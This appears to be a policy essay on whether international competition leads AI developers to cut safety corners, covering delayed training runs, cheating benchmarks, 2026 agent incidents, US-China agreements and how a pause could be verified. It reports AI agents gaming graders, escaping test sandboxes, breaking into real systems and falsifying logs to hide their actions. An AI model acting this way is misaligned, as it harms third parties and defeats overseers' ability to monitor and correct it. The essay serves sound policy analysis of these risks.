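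The delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than those figures suggest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median postponement of two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. A six-week delay can have such a small effect because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. Its staff can keep improving training methods and existing models while they wait, then begin the postponed run with better methods.

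Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more than the one-time postponement of this training run if the company keeps doing it, since the wait recurs with every new model. If it continued throughout the period when AI increasingly builds its own successors, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

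Outsiders can't easily check either promise. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself when the security work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, filed on October 26, and warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The newsletter's author thinks a delay probably did happen, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

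The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though some funds had to buy them that day because the company was joining a major share index. Anthropic had also released new models three weeks earlier, so it still had recent products to sell during the delay.

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. This is his own estimate, and the company did let selected partners use the model from April. But if the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic gave up more time to safety in the spring of 2026 than in the winter, just after dropping its formal promise to pause, so a written policy is an unreliable guide to how careful a company will be.

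### Precautions that nobody takes

Companies cite foreign rivals most clearly when explaining why they don't do more. In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Under the definition used here, declining to pause counts as cutting corners if Anthropic would have paused without a foreign rival.

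It is not clear that Amodei would pause AI development if there were no foreign competition. He also wrote that AI would bring great benefits and that he believed it could be built safely, and either belief could be enough for him to continue. The newsletter thezvi criticizes him for not saying whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country took part. His answer would show how much foreign competition matters to his decision.

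In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development jointly. In the letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that every company and every country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Employees are good witnesses to what their managers worry about, but the signatories did not indicate whether competition between companies or between countries matters more, and they did not identify any precaution that a company had dropped.

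### Different companies under the same flag

Recent tests suggest that some American AI companies are more careful than others. They all face the same Chinese competitors, so national rivalry does not seem to decide how careful a developer is. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, an American security start-up, published results on how often AI agents cheat at tasks, which is known as reward hacking. An agent might, for example, find the answer key or alter the program that checks its work.

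iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published a similar test called CheatBench in October. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives some of its results.

| Developer | Gray Swan, December 2026 | CheatBench, October 2026 |
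|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% | not among the scores reported |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2: 4.1% each | Claude Opus 5.5: 11% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | Gemini: 75% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7: 50.9% | Grok: 78% |
| DeepSeek (China) | not among the scores reported | DeepSeek: 75% |

The American models range from almost the best possible score to cheating most of the time, and in CheatBench the Chinese model scored the same as Google's. Pressure from China alone cannot explain such a wide range. It could still affect every American company, with some resisting it better than others. To detect that effect, we would need to know how each company behaved before its foreign rivals caught up.

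Google's results also show the risk of judging a company by one model. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although both were Google models facing the same competitors. Perhaps Google trained the newer model more carefully, or gave less attention to its cheaper Flash models. Differences between countries, or even between company cultures, would not account for that gap.

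Rankings change with the kind of test as well. Gray Swan also measured how often attackers could take control of an agent by hiding instructions in a document or web page. Google had one of the worst cheating scores, but its Gemini 4 Argon did best on this test. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for the worst performer, an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia.

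A cheating score measures how often a model takes a dishonest shortcut when testers leave one open. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as explaining that models often learn to cheat in training, because a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work. The company worries that a model that cheats when little is at stake may behave worse when the stakes are higher. This is plausible, but the score does not directly measure how models behave when the stakes are higher.

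Even a low rate of cheating can matter for an agent that works all day. If an agent had 100 separate chances to cheat and a 0.8% probability of taking each one, it would cheat at least once 55% of the time. However, a model with a high score might be too weak to do much damage, and a model might score low only because it recognised that it was being tested.

The score also doesn't measure how much effort a developer put into safety. A company might spend heavily on preventing cheating and fail, or reduce it mainly because customers complain about agents that fake their results. The same company might have poor protection against theft or spend very little time on tests for biological weapons. The results are good evidence that developers facing the same foreign rivals produce very different models, but only indirect evidence of how many precautions each developer took.

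### When models left their tests

The accidents of 2026 are the most obvious possible examples of harm from haste. In July, agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Amodei writes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading them.

Other American companies then reported similar incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued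 their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests.

OpenAI had another such incident on September 20, with a model still in training. The model was supposed to be offline, but it exploited a weakness in DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numbers, and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training and testing of its most powerful models until it had added more precautions.

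Several kinds of precaution failed in these cases. The barriers meant to isolate the models had gaps, and the models went through them instead of pausing for approval. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring worked well, but the response took two and a half hours, long enough for an agent running at computer speed to do a great deal.

The evidence that haste caused these failures is circumstantial. Four competing companies had similar accidents within a few months, which we would expect if all of them were rushing, but also if their models had all become good at finding gaps at about the same time. A badly configured test does little harm when the model inside it cannot hack anything, so engineers may have been making the same mistakes for years without consequences. Amodei warns in his September essay that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's dangers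 worse, but this is a general warning, not a finding about these accidents.

To show haste, an investigator would need something like evidence that managers refused a request for a properly isolated network because of a release date. Linking the haste to China would also require evidence that managers set that date with a Chinese competitor in mind.

The companies slowed some of their work after the accidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that serious controls to prevent such accidents still seemed to be missing. He wanted every frontier company to slow down in a way that outsiders could predict and verify, instead of each deciding separately after something had gone wrong.

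## Can competing states agree on shared precautions?

Governments have agreed on some shared precautions for AI, but mainly on ones that demand little of them. By December 2026 the United States and China had promised to warn each other of AI accidents, and other states had endorsed voluntary standards for testing. No state had agreed to slow its frontier developers or to let a rival's inspectors check their work. Such an agreement could benefit both powers, but nobody yet has a reliable way to monitor and enforce a limit on research.

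### Voluntary codes and common tests

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when it chaired the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies that includes the United States but not China. That October the G7 governments published a code of conduct with eleven actions for companies that build the most advanced AI. A company that follows it tests its models before and after release, publishes what they can and cannot do, protects their weights and shares information about incidents.

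The code is not legally binding. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published companies' own accounts of how they follow it. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. No inspector checks the accounts, though an outsider might notice that a company's account doesn't match its behaviour, or that it hasn't submitted one.

In 2024 a group of governments also set up a network of national AI safety institutes, which includes the American, British and Japanese institutes but no Chinese one. The members have promised only to develop testing methods together, so a breach would be hard to define. The work is still useful, because if the United States and China ever agreed to hold back models above a certain level of skill at cyberattacks, they would first need a test that gave the same result in both countries.

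### Warnings between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements. The texts are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council wrote "AI".

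The agreement is between the two governments and places no duty on companies. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would share. Without these details, neither government could easily show that the other had broken the agreement.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says a working channel would need each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, suggests an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

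The break-in at Hugging Face in July shows one way the channel could fail. VOA repeats a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. A government cannot warn others about something its own company has not noticed. The channel would still help if the victim noticed first, because the victim's government could ask whether the attack was deliberate before retaliating. The channel's main value is probably that it makes an accident less likely to turn into a conflict, though it does little to prevent the accident.

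Governments also have a reason to withhold details, because a full report of how a model escaped its test would reveal to the rival what an unreleased model can do and where its developer's security is weak. Triolo expects the channel to last only if the two sides can protect such information.

Trump has set narrow limits on cooperation. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He believed the country was at least a year ahead of China, a much larger lead than in published estimates, and saw no reason for the leading country to open up to its rival. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

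Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly wider agenda in November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would slow neither side much, since a country can explain how it tests for dangerous abilities without explaining how to build them.

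### Human control of weapons

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump announced afterwards that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He said both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but did not say what those would be.

Bessent was more specific, describing an understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi had already called in September for AI to stay "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks contained the military promise,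 so at most it binds two leaders who may remember it differently.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They would also have to define a major military action and decide how much a person must do. Suppose a commander approves a campaign in the morning and software then picks 500 targets during the day. The commander has little to do with most of the decisions, but an enemy watching the attack could not tell whether a person or software had made them.

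Biden and Xi made a narrower and clearer promise earlier, in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Outsiders cannot verify this promise either, but neither government has much reason to break it, because a leader who gave nuclear weapons to a machine would lose personal control of them. So the promise is weak evidence about whether rivals would accept a precaution they badly wanted to avoid.

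The United Nations is working on rules that would cover many more countries. On November 21, 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The instrument binds no state before it is adopted.

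The UN secretary-general asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding ban on some autonomous weapons and controls on others. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a few military powers can block the rest.

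The delay matters because the Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command running by October 2027, about a year before the experts are due to finish. Any ban would also be hard to police, since a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into one that chooses its own targets.

### The Paris Call and Japan's refusal

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The meeting was a useful test of whether competitors could agree on precautions, because those Macron asked them to endorse would barely slow anyone down. He wrote afterwards that he had got commitments from "everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

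Only six states signed the outcome document, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists as signatories ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Japan's Sakana AI, and four civil-society groups. Bessent and the leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone took part without signing. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that nobody officially represented the European Union, whose AI law applies in three of the six states. Google, Meta and the Chinese government have not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

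ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the signatories promised:

- Developers will publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build in ways to interrupt them.
- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.
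- Developers and governments will create a common framework for evaluating models, put the results that are not sensitive in a public database, and improve warnings about serious incidents.

The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The database could still expose some breaches, because people would notice if a company released a model without posting any results. But somebody must decide which results are too sensitive to publish, and the sensitive results will often be the most important ones.

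Japan's Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi warned the meeting about loss of control. ASCII (2026), a Japanese technology site, defines this as AI evading human monitoring and shutdown attempts, making it very hard for people to regain control. Takaichi said the effects would cross borders and states had to work together. She added that there were various ways to make frontier AI safe, including different approaches to oversight. The next day her chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said Japan had not joined the document because it was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach.

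Japan did not sign the Paris Call, even though it was already preparing legal duties and penalties stricter than anything in the text. Kihara's explanation is plausible, because ministers may not have wanted to sign an international text while they were still writing their own law. Japan may also have preferred the Hiroshima Process, which Takaichi promoted at the meeting, or been reluctant to sign without the United States. There is little sign that ministers were protecting a Japanese developer from foreign competition, since Sakana, one of the few Japanese developers the promises would burden, signed them.

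The Paris Call is weak mainly because the United States government did not sign it, although OpenAI and Anthropic did. If either company broke its promises, the six governments that signed could do little beyond what their existing laws allowed.

Allies also compete with one another. In June, when the United States cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, Macron called the decision "strictly nationalist" and said France would invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate* (2026) describes that dispute at the G7 summit, where OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum to set testing standards. Five months later, OpenAI had signed a text on such standards, but the US government had not.

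### Calls to slow down together

Governments have not yet agreed to anything that would slow frontier AI development. Amodei and the AI company employees who signed July's open letter want a joint slowdown.

A common objection is that pacing protects incumbents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the best models and millions of customers. If everyone had to stop at today's level, newcomers could not overtake them, and the leaders would save the cost of building the next model. Small companies would also find it harder to afford expensive audits.

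How serious this is depends on the rule. A limit that applied only above the current frontier could hurt the leaders considerably by holding them back while others caught up. A freeze on everyone's progress would keep the ranking as it is. China can make the same complaint about an international freeze, because it would keep the United States ahead.

An agreement between companies to slow down may also be illegal. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They argued that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. For customers, an agreement to improve products more slowly resembles an agreement to raise prices. But plaintiffs in such cases normally have to prove that an agreement exists, and executives can publicly favour a slowdown without having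 made one.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

In 1984, Congress reduced the antitrust risk for computer companies that were cooperating to develop technology faster, which they could justify by pointing to competition from Japan. AI companies that want to cooperate in slowing down have to explain why this would not help China. A law that set one limit for every American developer would remove the antitrust problem, because developers could comply without making agreements with each other.

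### How inspectors could check a pause

A pause in AI development would need much better checks than any existing agreement provides. The most detailed proposal, Plan A by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040.

The two countries would begin by declaring their AI chips and where they keep them. Inspectors would count the chips and could compare the totals with manufacturers' records. Only a few companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, can make advanced chips, so new ones are fairly easy to trace. Chips already in use are harder to trace, especially smuggled ones. Even a small undercount matters, because a country that owned two million chips and hid 1% of them would have 20,000 for secret work.

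Inspectors would then visit the data centres. A large data centre uses so much electricity that it is difficult to hide, but nobody can tell from outside whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. Under Plan A, developers could train models only in data centres that inspectors audit. Engineers might eventually make chips that run only approved models, although an inspector would still have to confirm that nobody had altered the chips.

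Research is the hardest to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them again with far more computing power. Inspectors might therefore detect an attempt to use a discovery even if they missed the discovery itself.

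Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on AI research. The institute's staff have drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Many of the 28 methods target people, because perhaps only tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview researchers or work full-time inside AI companies, as US inspectors have worked at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

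AI could do some of the monitoring. A program might read all of a company's code and report only violations, so no foreign inspector would see trade secrets. The inspectors would have to make sure the company showed the program everything and had not found a way to fool it. Scher acknowledges that some of the 28 methods are not ready and that others may prove undesirable.

Some treaty powers that look strong may also go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and that state cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

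Monitoring human researchers will become less useful as AI takes over more of the research. Anyone can copy an AI system that does research, and a small one may run on an ordinary computer. But inspectors could record everything an AI system does without the objections that people would have to being recorded.

### Why an agreement might run out

Even with good inspectors, a pause could become harder to enforce every month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to learn from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader has those 12 months to discover a secret programme and restart its own.

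This period shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In the model, computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with, so it catches up in less time, even though the gap between the two countries has not changed.

Gan gives each outcome an invented value. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If its rival catches it in time and restarts, it gets 1. Cheating does not pay if the chance of being caught in time, p, is high enough:

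p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 32%. If inspectors would find a violation at an average rate of m times a month, and the rival has w months to respond, then:

p = 1 − exp(−mw)

When w falls, m has to rise, and more frequent discoveries cost more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because that is all it gains by pausing together instead of racing. With Gan's numbers, the cost rises like this:

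| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The agreement therefore stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would not sign at all. If the follower also matched the leader's safety research and let inspectors verify this, the agreement could last 25.5 months.

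The exact dates mean little because they depend on invented values, but the reason for the decline is convincing. A five-year pause like the one in Plan A would probably need limits on new chips or far cheaper monitoring. The required 32% is also low. It makes cheating a net loss on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, and few governments would feel safe with those odds.

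A follower is harder to deter when its computing power is closer to the leader's. If it had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This gives the United States a reason to keep restricting chip sales even while it negotiates, although doing so would somewhat reduce China's trust.

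Gan is arguably too pessimistic in treating a follower that briefly overtakes a paused leader as having won something decisive. In the same calculation, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If only the final result mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating in this way.

### When only one country holds back

In Gan's model, restraint by the leading country can make the world more dangerous if the follower keeps racing. Gan considers two rules for the leader's developers: a monthly limit on the risk they may take, and a delay in using new models for research. Either rule makes the leader's own AI safer, but slows the leader most towards the end, when AI is most capable. The follower can then catch up at a high level of capability, and because it learns about safety only half as fast, it adds more danger than the leader removed.

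An early pause works much better. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the chance falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% if both pause for that long. The leader cannot safely pause alone for longer, because the follower would overtake it. Together they could pause for 24 months, which would reduce the chance to 7%.

These figures depend heavily on what happens after the first country finishes. Gan assumes that the winner can somehow also end the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower carries on with its own programme, the risk after a joint 24-month pause is 79%. A delay then helps little unless the follower also becomes more careful, so rivals have good reason to share safety research as well as agree to limit their speed.

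### Would rivals keep an agreement?

Rivals have made agreements about shared dangers before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Gan argues that cooperation on AI is easier because the shared stake is large and only two countries lead. In the models of restraint, two self-interested states can also both prefer a pause if the danger is great enough and each expects the other to keep its word.

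In Gan's model, mutual racing remains a stable outcome even when an agreement would make both countries better off. Each government has to believe that the other will comply, and compliance is harder to verify for AI than it was for missiles, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot count experiments. Inspections may also create a security risk, since an inspector who learns how a data centre works might help a spy steal an AI system's weights. Gan's model leaves out this risk because it counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes.

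Officials also have to agree that the danger is real. Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen meeting that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A president who thinks this way will accept a warning channel long before he accepts a pause. The accidents of 2026 have made governments more willing to talk. A worse accident might change how they compare the risks, but it could also make each side blame the other.

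Governments can begin the slow technical work of verification before they agree to a pause. The United States and China could exchange declarations of their largest data centres and let inspectors practise on a few of them, without either country slowing its AI development. If they later wanted a pause, they would already know how well they could count each other's chips.
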